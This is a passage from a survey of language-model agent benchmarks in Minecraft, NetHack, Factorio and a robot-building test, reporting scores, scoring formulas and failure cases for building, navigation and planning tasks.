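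The agent uses GPT-4o and Mineflayer. It splits a request into a short plan, usually three to five subtasks, and shows it to the player. If it lacks a necessary detail, it may ask one question. It then writes a program for each subtask, and another component reviews the code before it runs. If a subtask fails, the agent suggests a repair and the player decides what to do next.

The agent also remembers places, objects, preferences and past promises, and records whether it saw, heard or inferred each fact. Mohan Doss and colleagues give the example of a player who says "remember this as weapon_storage" and later asks for a pickaxe. The agent should then plan a trip there, ask whether the player wants iron or diamond, and save the answer as a preference.

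The rules forbid the agent from using out-of-world knowledge, such as the world's seed or a scan beyond the terrain that the game has loaded around it, and from using commands that create items or teleport the player. A run that breaks these rules does not count. But the loaded terrain includes hidden blocks, as *EviCraft* points out, so the agent can still get some information that a player could not see.

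*EviCraft* also measured how much agents benefit from terrain data they have not observed. Three mid-sized language models each played 50 one-hour games under each of two rules. When the agent's tools could use only what it had seen or touched, the models found a diamond in 32% to 40% of games. When the tools could use all the loaded terrain, the range was 76% to 94%. The strongest model in the test found a diamond in 72% of games under the stricter rule, a lower rate than any of the three achieved with the unobserved data.

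### What went wrong for the players

Eight players took part in the test of *MineNPC-Task*. GPT-4o divided their 44 requests into 216 subtasks and failed at 71 of them, or 33%. The paper sorts the failures as follows:

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 24 | A program with an invalid number of items |
| Inventory and tools | 10 | Harvesting with a pickaxe |
| Misunderstood context | 7 | A request with an unclear meaning |
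| References | 6 | "The block I'm looking at" |
| Navigation | 5 | A destination that moved |

These add up to 52, which leaves 19 failures unexplained. Nearly half of the 52 came from faulty programs. Another 13 came from misunderstanding what the player meant, which a clarifying question could in principle prevent.

The list of subtasks includes one clear planning mistake. For a pyramid with a five-by-five base, GPT-4o planned layers of four by four, three by three and two by two, with a single block on top. A layer four blocks wide cannot be centered on one five blocks wide, so the pyramid would be lopsided. Layers five, three and one blocks wide would have worked.

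The failure rate would be hard to compare with another model's because GPT-4o decided how to divide each request, and a model that used fewer, larger subtasks would have a different total. The paper describes its success tests as simple and machine-checkable, but the appendix contains a prompt for a language model that judges whether a subtask is complete, and this judge can be wrong, like Voyager's critic. The study included no version without memory or questions, so the results do not show how much either helped.

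Five of the eight players got the agent to complete a task it had previously failed. They did this by simplifying the goal, adding details such as coordinates, or guiding it by hand. Six said its memory was useful, though several wanted it to last longer so that they would not have to correct the same mistake twice.

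## Tests of building and navigation, 2024 to 2026

GPT-4o's lopsided pyramid was a spatial error that knowing more recipes would not have prevented. Several groups have designed benchmarks for spatial planning, in which agents build structures or navigate unfamiliar places. These tasks involve little or no crafting, so remembering the tech tree hardly helps.

### Blueprints and screenshots, 2025

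In *MineAnyBuild* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the model has to plan a whole structure in a single answer. It receives an instruction, such as to build an apple with a black stem, and replies with a blueprint, a three-dimensional grid that gives the block for each position. Mineflayer then places the blocks, but the model never sees the result.

Wei and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mark the designs out of 10, with zero for any blueprint that did not run. They tested 13 models, and GPT-4o came first with 41 points out of 100, averaged over five categories of task. One category has commonsense questions, such as whether a refrigerator belongs in a bathroom. GPT-4o scored 7.3 out of 10 on those questions, but between 2.7 and 4.8 in the three categories that require a blueprint. One of those three is mostly copying, because the instruction lists the position of every block layer by layer, but the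 best score in it was still 5.1.

Another category consists of 1,900 puzzles about rotating shapes. The model either picks which of four block objects matches or differs from a given one, or decides whether two pictures show the same object. Guessing would get at least 25% right. Eleven of the 13 models scored below 25%, and the best scored 26.7%, so there is no sign that any of them could do the task.

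When a blueprint failed, it was often because the model could not turn a sensible verbal design into coordinates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, stacked the five Olympic rings on top of one another instead of laying them out in one plane. Designs that needed curves or asymmetry tended to come out as boxes. All 13 models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

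*VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) let the agent see its work by replacing Voyager's GPT-4 with GPT-4o and giving a screenshot to each part of the system: the curriculum, the programmer and the critic. Smyth and Suglia also rewrote the prompts, which had discouraged building. The agent tried to build each of five structures ten times, with half the attempts in a flat world and half in natural terrain.

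| Structure | Flat world | Natural terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Pole, 3 blocks high | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Wall, 4 by 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Stairs, 3 blocks high | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Nether portal | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Pyramid with three layers | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |

The agent did better on the stairs than on the wall, although the stairs are the more complicated shape. Smyth and Suglia suggest that the instructions were the reason. The prompt described the stairs as three adjacent pillars, one, two and three blocks high, so a person had already done part of the planning, whereas the prompt for the wall gave only its size. The agent built the pyramid in only two of ten attempts, even though the prompt gave the size and position of all three layers.

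On natural terrain the agent often failed to find a flat spot, and it did not change its approach after repeated failures. Like Voyager, it writes one program for the whole structure and gets feedback only when the program ends, so it cannot notice a misplaced block halfway up. The critic passed 20 structures, and 18 of them were correct.

When the agent chose its own projects, it completed an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 rounds of programming. The results show that this agent can build simple things, but Smyth and Suglia did not repeat the building tests without screenshots, so the results don't show how much the screenshots helped. In separate tests of resource gathering, adding screenshots made no clear difference.

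### MineCEraft: instructions from an engineer

*MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules, not a model, to judge what agents build. A professor of construction engineering designed the tasks, and the team varied their sizes, materials and wording to get 723 instructions in 17 categories, including roofs, houses, bridges and domes. For an instruction such as "Build an arch bridge", any bridge that meets the requirements passes. Some tasks change partway through, as when a client asks for three rooms and then wants four.

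The agent is MINDcraft, working alone. It plans the structure in words and then writes a program to build it. Software reads the log of placed blocks and applies whichever of these checks are relevant:

| Check | How the software tests it |
|---|---|
| Material | Counts the blocks of each type, sometimes only in one part, such as the corners |
| Shape | Tests for symmetry, curvature, separate supports, enclosed rooms or a clear way out |
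| Size | Compares length, width and height with the instruction |
| Floating blocks | Starts from the blocks at ground level, moves through shared faces, and fails the structure if it cannot reach every block |
| Order | Looks for the materials in the required sequence, such as columns before the roof |
| Strength | Simulates the stress in the structure |
| Efficiency | Measures the distance between each block and the next one placed |

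To solve a problem, the agent has to pass every relevant check in the first five rows. Strength and efficiency receive separate scores.

Minecraft lets most blocks float, so the fourth check adds a rule from the real world. The strength score goes further by simulating the blocks as an elastic material. It compares the highest stress in the structure with the highest stress in a good design by a person. In one task, the agent has to support a ten-by-ten roof on exactly five columns, as stably as possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the central column right against another one, and the stress peaked at about 140 megapascals. The peak is about 60 in an evenly spaced layout, so the agent's roof would score 60/140, or about 0.43.

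Rules like these are easy to run and consistent, but they can fail to measure what a task is meant to test. To count rooms, the software takes a horizontal slice at walking height, marks every empty space it can reach from outside, and counts the empty areas left over. It therefore misses a room with an open doorway, because the marking spreads in through the gap, but counts a sealed room with no door. The check on building order needs only one block of each material in the right sequence, so an agent could pass by laying half the roof, then the columns, then another roof block. Lee and colleagues compared the automatic results with manual inspection, and they say that a structure that passes every check is not necessarily a good one.

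### Walking distance on a ten-by-ten floor

The efficiency score treats the blocks as if a worker had to walk from each one to the next:

```
efficiency = min(1, (n − 1) / L)
```

Here n is the number of blocks, and L is the sum of the distances between consecutively placed blocks. Distance is counted along the grid, so a diagonal neighbour is two steps away. If every block is placed next to the previous one, L equals n − 1 and the score is 1.

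An agent laying a floor of ten rows with ten blocks each can start every row from the same side, which means going back across the floor nine times. Or it can lay one row from left to right and the next from right to left, as people usually mow a lawn.

| Method | Steps within rows | Steps between rows | L | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always from the same side | 10 × 9 = 90 | 9 × 10 = 90 | 180 | 99/180 = 0.55 |
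| Back and forth | 10 × 9 = 90 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 99 | 99/99 = 1 |

For a square floor with k blocks on each side, the first method scores (k + 1)/(2k), which approaches one half as the floor gets larger.

A simple program with one loop for the rows and another inside it for the blocks in each row always starts from the same side. On a 25-task subset, ten of the 15 models that Lee and colleagues tested had average efficiency scores between 54% and 55%, about the score this program would get. The two people who took the test averaged 96%.

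These scores are weak evidence that the models cannot plan a route. The bot in this test places blocks instantly with a game command instead of walking to them, so the models had no reason to choose a shorter route. Lee and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the instruction for laying a foundation. Adding "Let's think step by step" left Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Pro at 58.3%, the simple loop's score on a six-by-six floor. Adding a sentence about ordering the blocks to shorten the path raised Gemini 3 Pro to 100% and the other two to 79.2%. The latter score is halfway between 58.3% and 100%, which would fit a switch to the better path in half of the cases. Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the four models in the main test, did not improve.

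### How many structures passed

The next table gives the share of problems in which the agent passed every check of each type. Not every check applies to every problem.

| Check | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 90% | 65% | 69% | 28% |
| Shape | 38% | 32% | 20% | 2% |
| Size | 77% | 53% | 39% | 2% |
| No floating blocks | 68% | 92% | 53% | 51% |
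| Problem solved | 39.6% | 38.3% | 26.6% | 0.4% |

The table omits the check on order because the paper gives conflicting figures for it. GPT-5-mini passes 69% of the time in one of the paper's tables and 98% in another, and the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 conflict in a similar way. The check applies to only about a fifth of the problems, so any error in it would have a limited effect on the totals.

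Shape was the hardest requirement for GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Pro solved almost the same number of problems. GPT-5-mini followed the specification more closely but left blocks floating in about a third of its structures. Gemini 3 Pro rarely left any floating but more often got the material or size wrong.

Two construction engineers who also play Minecraft solved about 90% of the 25-task subset. They built by hand and could see their work, whereas the models worked from text alone, so the gap between 40% and 90% does not measure planning alone. The gap is still large for such basic structures, especially since the models could place any block instantly.

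### The 56-plank cabin

The models did better than the people at one task, which was to build the largest possible single-room cabin with 56 oak planks. Lee and colleagues consider the best answer to be a hollow cube four blocks on each side. A solid cube of that size contains 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 blocks, and removing the 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 in the middle leaves 56. The models often found this solution, but neither engineer did, even after several tries.

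Lee and colleagues conclude that models are good at spatial problems that reduce to a formula. The example supports this, but it depends on reading the task as asking for a cabin with a plank floor and no door. If the cabin stands on bare ground, the same 56 planks can enclose a larger room. Walls two blocks high around a six-by-four rectangle take 32 planks and the roof takes 24, and the room inside has a volume of 16 blocks rather than the cube's 8.

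### How much the prompt matters

The agent's standing instructions, taken from MINDcraft, included "Be very brief in your responses". When Lee and colleagues removed that sentence, the share of structures built in the right order rose from about 60% to 100% for GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's strength score rose from 56% to 92%. But Claude and Gemini left floating blocks more often, and GPT-5-mini and Claude did worse on shape. These figures are rough because they come from the 25-task subset, where only about five tasks test building order. Still, the low scores for order may be due as much to the instruction to be brief as to poor planning.

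Small changes in the task's wording also affected results. On a set of roof and column tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always got the shape right when the instruction said "construct", but only half the time when it said "build". The reported percentages are all multiples of 25, so each may be based on only a few tasks.

The results are also behind the state of the art, since the newest Claude model tested, Sonnet 4.6, is older than Claude Opus 5.5. Lee and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 only on the subset, where all 15 models passed between 24% and 64% of the individual shape checks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of the models, and the two engineers passed 99%.

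### Mine Odyssey: finding the way through real places

Players in the BuildTheEarth project recreate real places in Minecraft. *Mine Odyssey* sets 180 routes in 30 of these reconstructions, including the White House, Hagia Sophia, Ueno Park in Tokyo and the ocean liner Queen Mary. Each route has between two and twelve stops, which the agent has to visit in a given order. People walked the routes first to make sure they were possible.

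The difficulty is in finding entrances, stairs and ways around obstacles. There are no monsters and nothing to craft, and the player cannot break or place blocks. The agent sees first-person screenshots and can open an overhead map that shows its destinations but not their height. A marker also appears in the main view once the destination is within 32 blocks. The agent moves by typing commands to turn a number of degrees or walk forward for a number of seconds, and it can combine these into scripts with calculations and loops.

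The agent cannot use automatic pathfinding or teleporting, because tools like those *EviCraft* examines would find the way for it. For similar reasons, its scripts run in an isolated workspace where they cannot read the saved world or the exact position of a stop.

Once a second, even while the model thinks, software compares the player's position with the next stop, and the player has arrived if two conditions hold:

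- The straight-line distance to the stop is less than 3.5 blocks.
- The difference in height is at most 1.5 blocks.

A player three blocks to the side of a stop and one block above it is √10 (about 3.2) blocks away and counts as having arrived. A player three blocks directly above the stop is closer, but fails the second condition and is probably on the wrong floor. Walls don't affect the result, so a player on the far side of a thin wall can count as having arrived.

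The agent gets no credit for visiting a later stop early. After the last stop, it also has to declare that it has finished. It has at most 500 decisions and six hours for each route.

### Success weighted by path length

An agent that wanders through a whole palace before finding the right bedroom has succeeded, but not efficiently. The researchers therefore also report success weighted by path length, or SPL:

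```
SPL = (1/N) Σ S · L / max(L, P)
```

The sum covers all N routes. S is 1 if the agent completed the route and 0 otherwise, P is the distance the agent travelled, and L is the length of a reference path. An ordinary A* search finds the reference path, using the same method as the Mineflayer pathfinding plugin but with full knowledge of the map.

For example, an agent might attempt three routes, each with a reference path of 400 blocks. It completes the first in 500 blocks and the second in 1,000, but fails the third. The routes contribute 400/500 = 0.8, 400/1,000 = 0.4 and 0, so the SPL is 1.2/3 = 0.4, while the plain success rate is 67%.

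The measure is approximate. The search leaves out swimming and jumps across gaps, so the reference path is not always the shortest, and sampling once a second can miss the player's small movements.

### Success outdoors and indoors

| Model and reasoning effort | All 180 routes | Outdoors (125) | Indoors (55) | SPL | Decisions per route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 85.6% | 87.2% | 81.8% | 53.7% | 106 |
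| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 73.9% | 78.4% | 63.6% | 50.4% | 251 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | 50.6% | 58.4% | 32.7% | 24.3% | 243 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 43.9% | 51.2% | 27.3% | 22.9% | 306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 26.7% | 28.0% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 410 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, maximum | 23.9% | 30.4% | 9.1% | 11.6% | 363 |
| Grok 4.6, extra high | 17.2% | 20.8% | 9.1% | 7.8% | 402 |
| GLM-5.3-flash, maximum | 15.6% | 19.2% | 7.3% | 5.7% | 358 |

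All eight models used the same interface and had the same limits, so the differences in their results come mostly from the models themselves. GPT-6 Astra completed more than three times as many routes as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with less than a third as many decisions. It generated about 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) per route, compared with DeepSeek's 618,000.

Every model did worse indoors, where the next stop may be on another floor and the map doesn't show height. The indoor routes also differ from the outdoor ones in other ways, which may partly explain the lower results. GPT-6 Astra completed 45 of the 55 indoor routes and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 35.

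The two leaders were closer by other measures. Opus 5.5 reached 86% of the intermediate stops and Astra 89%, so many of Opus 5.5's failures came late in the route. Failed routes add nothing to the SPL, so dividing it by the success rate gives the average efficiency on completed routes, which was 68% for Opus 5.5 and 63% for Astra. Opus 5.5 took slightly more direct routes when it succeeded, though it may have succeeded mainly on the easier ones.

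The weakest models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3-flash, missed the first stop on about half of all routes.

### Thinking longer

The researchers ran Claude Opus 5 with four settings for how much it reasons before acting. Its success rate rose from 35.0% at the lowest setting to 39.4%, 44.4% and then 50.6% at the highest. The average distance it walked fell from 4,454 blocks to 2,020. The number of decisions rose by only 11%, so the agent mainly reasoned more about each decision. The cost per route rose from about $10 to $19.

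Most of the gain came outdoors, where Opus 5 completed 49 routes at the lowest setting and 73 at the highest. Indoors, the number of completed routes rose from 14 to 18. Unlike the Qwen3-VL models in MineExplorer, Opus 5 could already control the player well enough to benefit from longer reasoning.

### A line on the ground

The researchers also changed what the agent sees for two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-flash. The table gives the effect on the success rate in percentage points.

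| Change | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, a small map and markers visible at any distance | +6.1 | +4.0 |
| Camera behind the player | +4.5 | +4.0 |
| Six directions in one picture | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Route drawn on the ground | −2.8 | 0.0 |
| Midnight, with a torch | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Rain outdoors | −3.9 | −2.2 |

Each route is worth 0.56 percentage points, so most of these changes amount to a few routes. GLM-5.3-flash scored 15.6% in the main test but about 18% in the baseline runs here, a difference as large as several of the effects. Only the effects in the first two rows are clearly larger than that difference.

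In the drawn-route test, a pathfinding program laid a green trail with yellow arrows along the ground to the destination, and the agent only had to follow it. Success did not rise, though both models reached slightly more of the intermediate stops. If the main difficulty had been working out where to go, success should have risen sharply, so these two models apparently had trouble recognising the trail in a screenshot or keeping the player on it.

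The same two models improved much more in LiveCraft when tools handled both perception and steering. Xie and colleagues found that the basic tools raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score on its 20 player-made maps from 5.9 points to 19.0, and GLM-5.3-flash's from 7.4 to 14.7. Across all four models they tested, the average score on maps that allow slow decisions, such as puzzles and mazes, rose from 9.6 to 28.0.

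The drawn route may have a different effect on stronger models. *Mine Odyssey* did not test it with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which completed most routes without that help.

### A blocked passage in the White House

On one route through the White House, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra both had to reach the Queen's Bedroom and came in through the same doorway on the west side. The passage ahead was blocked. DeepSeek identified the blockage but went round the same nearby rooms for 143 minutes until it reached its decision limit. Astra looked around, then took a 2.4-minute detour back to a doorway on the south side and along the hallway around the wall to the bedroom.

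This replanning failure is unusual because DeepSeek had identified the problem and still did not give up on that part of the building. Grok 4.6 similarly searched an upper floor of the Plaza Hotel for 136 minutes. Astra explored the same floor, went back downstairs and found its target in under 13 minutes. Claude Opus 5 had a different problem in Hagia Sophia. It walked towards a closed door and left without looking into the staircase on its right, although the opening was visible in its screenshot. Astra turned right and went up the stairs.

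The researchers chose these cases, but they also counted how often each agent stayed within one block of the same spot for at least ten decisions in a row. Astra spent 2.7% of its decisions this way and Gemini 3.8 Flash 51.7%, often reopening the map or processing screenshots without moving. The count understates how much time the agents lost, because it misses an agent that circles through several rooms, as DeepSeek did.

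Scripts helped the agents that used them well. Astra first tried single movements to climb a square stairwell in the Plaza Hotel. It then combined four short walks and four turns into one command, which took the player up a full circuit of the stairs. When that worked, it put the same movements in a loop and climbed three more circuits with a single decision. Like Voyager, it turned a successful action into a program it could repeat.

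### Comparing builders with navigators

The 40% success rate in MineCEraft, a building test, and the 86% in Mine Odyssey, a navigation test, do not show that models navigate better than they build. The tests had no models in common, and those in MineCEraft were generally older. The MineCEraft models also worked from text and placed blocks instantly, while those in Mine Odyssey worked from screenshots and had to move the player themselves.

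Together, the tests show that agents can fail badly at spatial tasks in which recipes hardly matter, so the tech tree does not explain all of their trouble with long tasks in Minecraft. The tests also suggest that what an agent can do should be assessed separately from what it does by default. Gemini 3 Pro laid its blocks in an inefficient order until one added sentence changed that, so it already had the ability. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by contrast, did no better when given the solution as a drawn route.

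Two tests can rank the same models differently even when both use screenshots. GPT-6 Astra came first in Mine Odyssey. In LiveCraft, it came last of the four models that Xie and colleagues tested with the screen and keyboard, and it often stopped early. An agent in Mine Odyssey can run a command, wait, stop the current command or declare the route finished, but it has no action for giving up.

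## The same methods in other games, 2024 to 2026

Minecraft gives agents advantages that not every game offers. The models' training data includes a great deal of text about it, a library or a trained network can handle the movement, and a player who dies can come back and carry on. Most of the agents described so far, though not SIMA 2, have played only Minecraft, so tests in other games help show which findings are specific to it. NetHack's players have documented its rules thoroughly, but one death ends the game. In Factorio the agent writes programs, as Voyager did, and has to make many machines work together. In BuilderBench the agent controls a simulated robot and has to work out by trial and error how to build each structure.

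### BALROG: six games, with and without pictures

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, tested language models on six existing games:

| Game | What the player does | Time for a person to master it |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follows short instructions on a grid, such as fetching a key | Seconds |
| TextWorld | Explores a house and uses objects through typed commands | Minutes |
| Crafter | Gathers, crafts and survives in a flat, simplified version of Minecraft | Hours |
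| Baba Is AI | Solves puzzles by pushing words that change the rules | Hours |
| MiniHack | Completes short challenges built from parts of NetHack | Hours |
| NetHack | Explores a large dungeon full of monsters | Years |

The model received the rules, a list of actions and up to 16 recent observations, and replied with one action. The harness had no planner, skill library or notebook. In one condition, the model read a text description of the current situation, with details such as how many steps away the nearest wall was. In the other, it also saw a picture. The table shows average progress across the games.

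| Model | Text only | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 27.3% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 16.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.6% | 14.9% |

GPT-4o and both Llama models did clearly worse with the picture, even though they still had the text. The columns are not quite comparable, because TextWorld has no pictures and so is presumably left out of the second. That would explain Gemini 1.5 Pro's apparent gain, since it scored zero in TextWorld after Google's software wrongly flagged the prompts as unsafe. Without that zero, its text average would be 21.0 × 6/5 = 25.2%, almost the same as its score with pictures. GPT-4o's drop may be overstated, because it was one of the two best models in TextWorld and that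 may have raised its text average.

In LiveCraft, Claude Opus 5.5 did better at controlling the keyboard with both screenshots and text than with either alone, so images no longer hurt every model's performance.

### Knowing a rule and acting on it

In NetHack, the models often walked out of the dungeon soon after starting, which ends the game immediately. When Paglieri and colleagues asked them about this in a separate conversation, the models correctly answered that leaving would be fatal. The models also knew that rotten food can kill, but often died from eating it. Some died of overeating although the prompt advised against it.

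Paglieri and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing" gap. DEPS had a similar problem in Minecraft when it miscounted materials that its own plan listed correctly. However, a correct answer about rotten food shows less than it might seem to, because the question already points to the danger. During play, the agent has to notice the danger itself while dealing with everything else on the screen.

Other failures resembled those in the building and navigation tests. Agents let monsters corner them in corridors, and in TextWorld they returned to rooms they had already searched while missing others. No model solved any of MiniHack's Boxoban puzzles, in which one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

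All the models did very badly at NetHack itself. In BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, 0% is the starting point and 100% is winning the game. An agent's score depends on how deep it gets in the dungeon or how experienced its character becomes, whichever gives the higher score. OpenAI's o1-preview came first with 1.57%. GPT-4o averaged 0.37% over five games with a standard error of 0.37, which is only possible if four of the five scored zero. The best single game reached the third level of the dungeon.

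These scores are now out of date. A language-model agent won NetHack in September 2026, which would count as 100% on this scale, although it used a much more capable harness than BALROG's.

### Factorio: building a factory in Python

In Factorio, the player mines raw materials and builds machines that turn them into more complex products, up to a space rocket. A Minecraft player can craft an item once and move on, but a Factorio player needs a steady supply, and one misplaced machine can stop the whole factory.

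Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025), in *Factorio Learning Environment*, had language models play by writing Python programs. The interface has 10 functions for looking things up and 13 for acting. The model doesn't see the factory, only error messages and whatever its program prints, so it has to decide what to check. It can save positions, objects and functions for later programs, but a saved object describes a machine as it was when the program looked it up, so it may be out of date.

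A program for a simple iron mine might work like this:

1. `nearest` returns the position of the closest iron ore.
2. `place_entity` puts a mining drill there, facing north.
3. `place_entity_next_to` puts a chest where the drill drops its ore.
4. An `assert` statement checks that the drill is working, and stops the program with an error if it is not.

Step 4 guards against silent failures, such as digging iron with a wooden pickaxe in Minecraft. A drill without fuel or power would fail the check immediately, but the agent has to think of adding the check.

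Like Mineflayer, the library handles much of the detailed movement, including walking, and `connect_entities` routes the connection between two machines. The model still has to choose where each machine goes and which way it faces, so it has more spatial planning to do than with Voyager's primitives.

The researchers used two kinds of test:

| | Lab-play | Open-play |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make one product at a set rate | Build the largest possible factory |
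| Starting position | All necessary items, with all technology unlocked | A new map |
| Length | 128 calls to the game | 5,000 steps |
| Repetitions | 4 per task | 8 per model |
| Result | Whether the factory reaches the required rate | Value of everything produced, and number of milestones |

Lab-play has 24 tasks. The simplest, mining iron ore, needs at most two machines, while the hardest needs close to 100. Tasks for solid products require 16 items per minute of game time. The production score in open-play gives more credit for items that take more processing. In one example, the raw materials for a plastics factory were worth 224 points, and the factory that turned them into 40 plastic bars a minute scored 352. The score has no upper limit, so in principle it can still separate models far better than today's.

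Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the six models but completed only 7 of the 24 lab tasks. In open-play its median production score was 293,206, more than five times the 54,998 of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, but it reached 28 milestones to Llama's 26. The two therefore differed mostly in how much they produced, rather than in how many new kinds of item or technology they reached. A test that only counted different items, as Voyager's did, would not have shown most of this difference.

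On the harder lab tasks, the agents often made quick progress at first, then stopped improving or went backwards because they broke existing parts of the factory while trying to add new ones. Even the best models had trouble coordinating more than six machines to make products with over three ingredients. Hopkins and colleagues attribute these failures to weak spatial reasoning and poor error correction.

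The harness may have contributed. It keeps the last 32 programs and their results in full, but condenses everything earlier into a 1,024-token report. An agent with such a short record of its layout could easily build over a working section. The models were also from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about what current models can do.

### GPT-6 Astra wins NetHack

NetHack (1987) is a much longer test of the gap between knowing what to do and doing it. The player must take the Amulet of Yendor from a high priest at the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the top. The player must then cross several other worlds, the Elemental Planes, and offer the amulet at the right altar on the Astral Plane. Players call this ascending. A player who dies must start again in a new dungeon. The Gemini agents that killed Minecraft's dragon died 605 times along the way, so their approach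 would not have worked here.

*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won the game on 21 September 2026, after 37,140 game turns. As far as Kenny could determine, no language-model agent had won it before. Astra played version 3.6.7 through a terminal on the public server Hardfought. Its character was a dwarven Valkyrie, a strong fighter. It nearly won on its first attempt and succeeded on its third.

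Astra also built its own harness, which has four main parts:

- Observations come from the terminal as text, with some added structure.
- The agent can send actions in batches, but the harness doesn't blindly hold down a key. This matters because a monster might appear two steps into a ten-step walk.
- Helper programs take care of tedious work.
- The agent keeps its memory in files, so it does not depend on one enormous conversation.

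These parts do some of the same jobs as the components researchers wrote by hand for Minecraft. Helper programs, like Voyager's skills, save the model from repeating routine decisions, and files let it keep information longer than the 16 observations BALROG allowed.

Astra could consult outside information during the game, including NetHack's source code, which human players also use. The source code gives the exact rules but not the map of the current dungeon, so it differs from the privileged state that Mineflayer provides. Because Astra could look up the rules, the game tested whether it could apply them through a long and dangerous game, not whether it could discover them.

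In a 30 January 2026 post on the same blog, *Vaguely Aligned*, Kenny had described building a NetHack harness by hand. The models of the time struggled with it, and Kenny believed that an agent would win only if a person carefully designed its interface and the information it received. Astra's victory changed Kenny's mind, because Kenny had neither written nor read the new harness's code.

The win shows that a person did not need to design the harness. Both the model and the harness had changed since January, so the harness may still have been important. Running Astra with the old harness, or an older model with the new one, would help separate their effects. Astra won only one of three attempts, so its success rate is also very uncertain.

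### A search program that wins most games

Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, count two ordinary programs that had already ascended by 2020. One of them, SWAGGINZZZ, won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers, a trick that NetHack's developers soon blocked.

Ryan and colleagues work at Antithesis, which makes software for finding bugs in other software. They argue that the earlier bots and GPT-6 Astra won only narrowly, with lucky seeds and characters suited to beginners, and that no one had made a system that could win quickly and reliably with any character. Their objection about characters clearly applies to Astra, which played a Valkyrie. Three games are too few to tell how much luck mattered, but Astra came close on its first attempt, which suggests that its win was not a complete fluke.

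In their own system, people or AI agents describe part of a strategy, and a search program fills in the rest by trying possibilities. The system finds a way to win within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds, and when it succeeds, it usually takes less than two minutes.

This task differs from Astra's. A search program can try many continuations and keep one that works, so a death sets it back only a little. Astra had to choose each action without knowing how it would turn out, and one fatal mistake would have ended the game. Ryan and colleagues have shown that software can quickly find a winning path in most NetHack seeds, but their result does not measure how well an agent would play a single game without retries.

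### BuilderBench: structures that need experiments

NetHack's source code and players' guides contain most of what an agent needs to know. *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, by Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, describes BuilderBench, a test meant to make such knowledge insufficient. An agent controls a simulated robot arm and has to arrange cubes at given positions so that they stay there. Some of the more than 50 tasks need counterweights, or temporary supports that the robot later removes.

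The agent receives the positions of the arm and the cubes as text. It can choose `pick_and_place`, which moves a cube to a given position and lets go, or `pick_and_hold`, which keeps holding it. It can also steer the arm directly. The high-level actions do not avoid collisions, so the arm may knock over other cubes.

As of March 2026, agents based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash put some cubes in the right place on the hard tasks but failed to solve them. Ghugare and colleagues looked closely at the Opus 4.6 agent. It got three attempts at each task and summarized what it had learned so that it could use the summary in later attempts.

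One of the hard tasks is a T made of three cubes, with two cubes side by side on top of one. Each cube is 4 centimetres wide. The centre of each upper cube is 2 centimetres to one side of the lower cube's centre, exactly above its edge, so the upper cube easily falls off. The solution is to turn the lower cube by 45 degrees. Half of its diagonal is

```
4 × √2 / 2 ≈ 2.8 centimetres
```

so its corners now reach 0.8 centimetres beyond the centres of the upper cubes and can support them. The agent saw the first upper cube slide off and understood that the overlap was too small. But it guessed that the two upper cubes would steady each other once both were in place, and planned to repeat much the same placement with small adjustments.

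It failed at three other tasks in related ways:

| Task | What would have worked | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes in mid-air, one above the other | Stack them, then lift and hold both together | Supposed that an invisible base would support them, although a cube had already fallen to the ground there |
| Four cubes packed into a rotated square | Plan the placements so that cubes and gripper don't collide | Tried to put cubes where others already were, and blamed one way of gripping without testing it |
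| A leaning staircase | Use counterweights and temporary supports | Kept placing cubes directly in their final positions |

Ghugare and colleagues think the main problem is a lack of exploration. The agents nearly always chose the action that seemed most likely to finish the task immediately, and seldom tried something just to learn from it. They also rarely considered unusual plans, even when they generated tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. In ADAM, the Minecraft agent that learned altered recipes, the software ran a fixed series of experiments and the model only had to interpret the results. BuilderBench's agents had to think of the experiments themselves, which may be harder.

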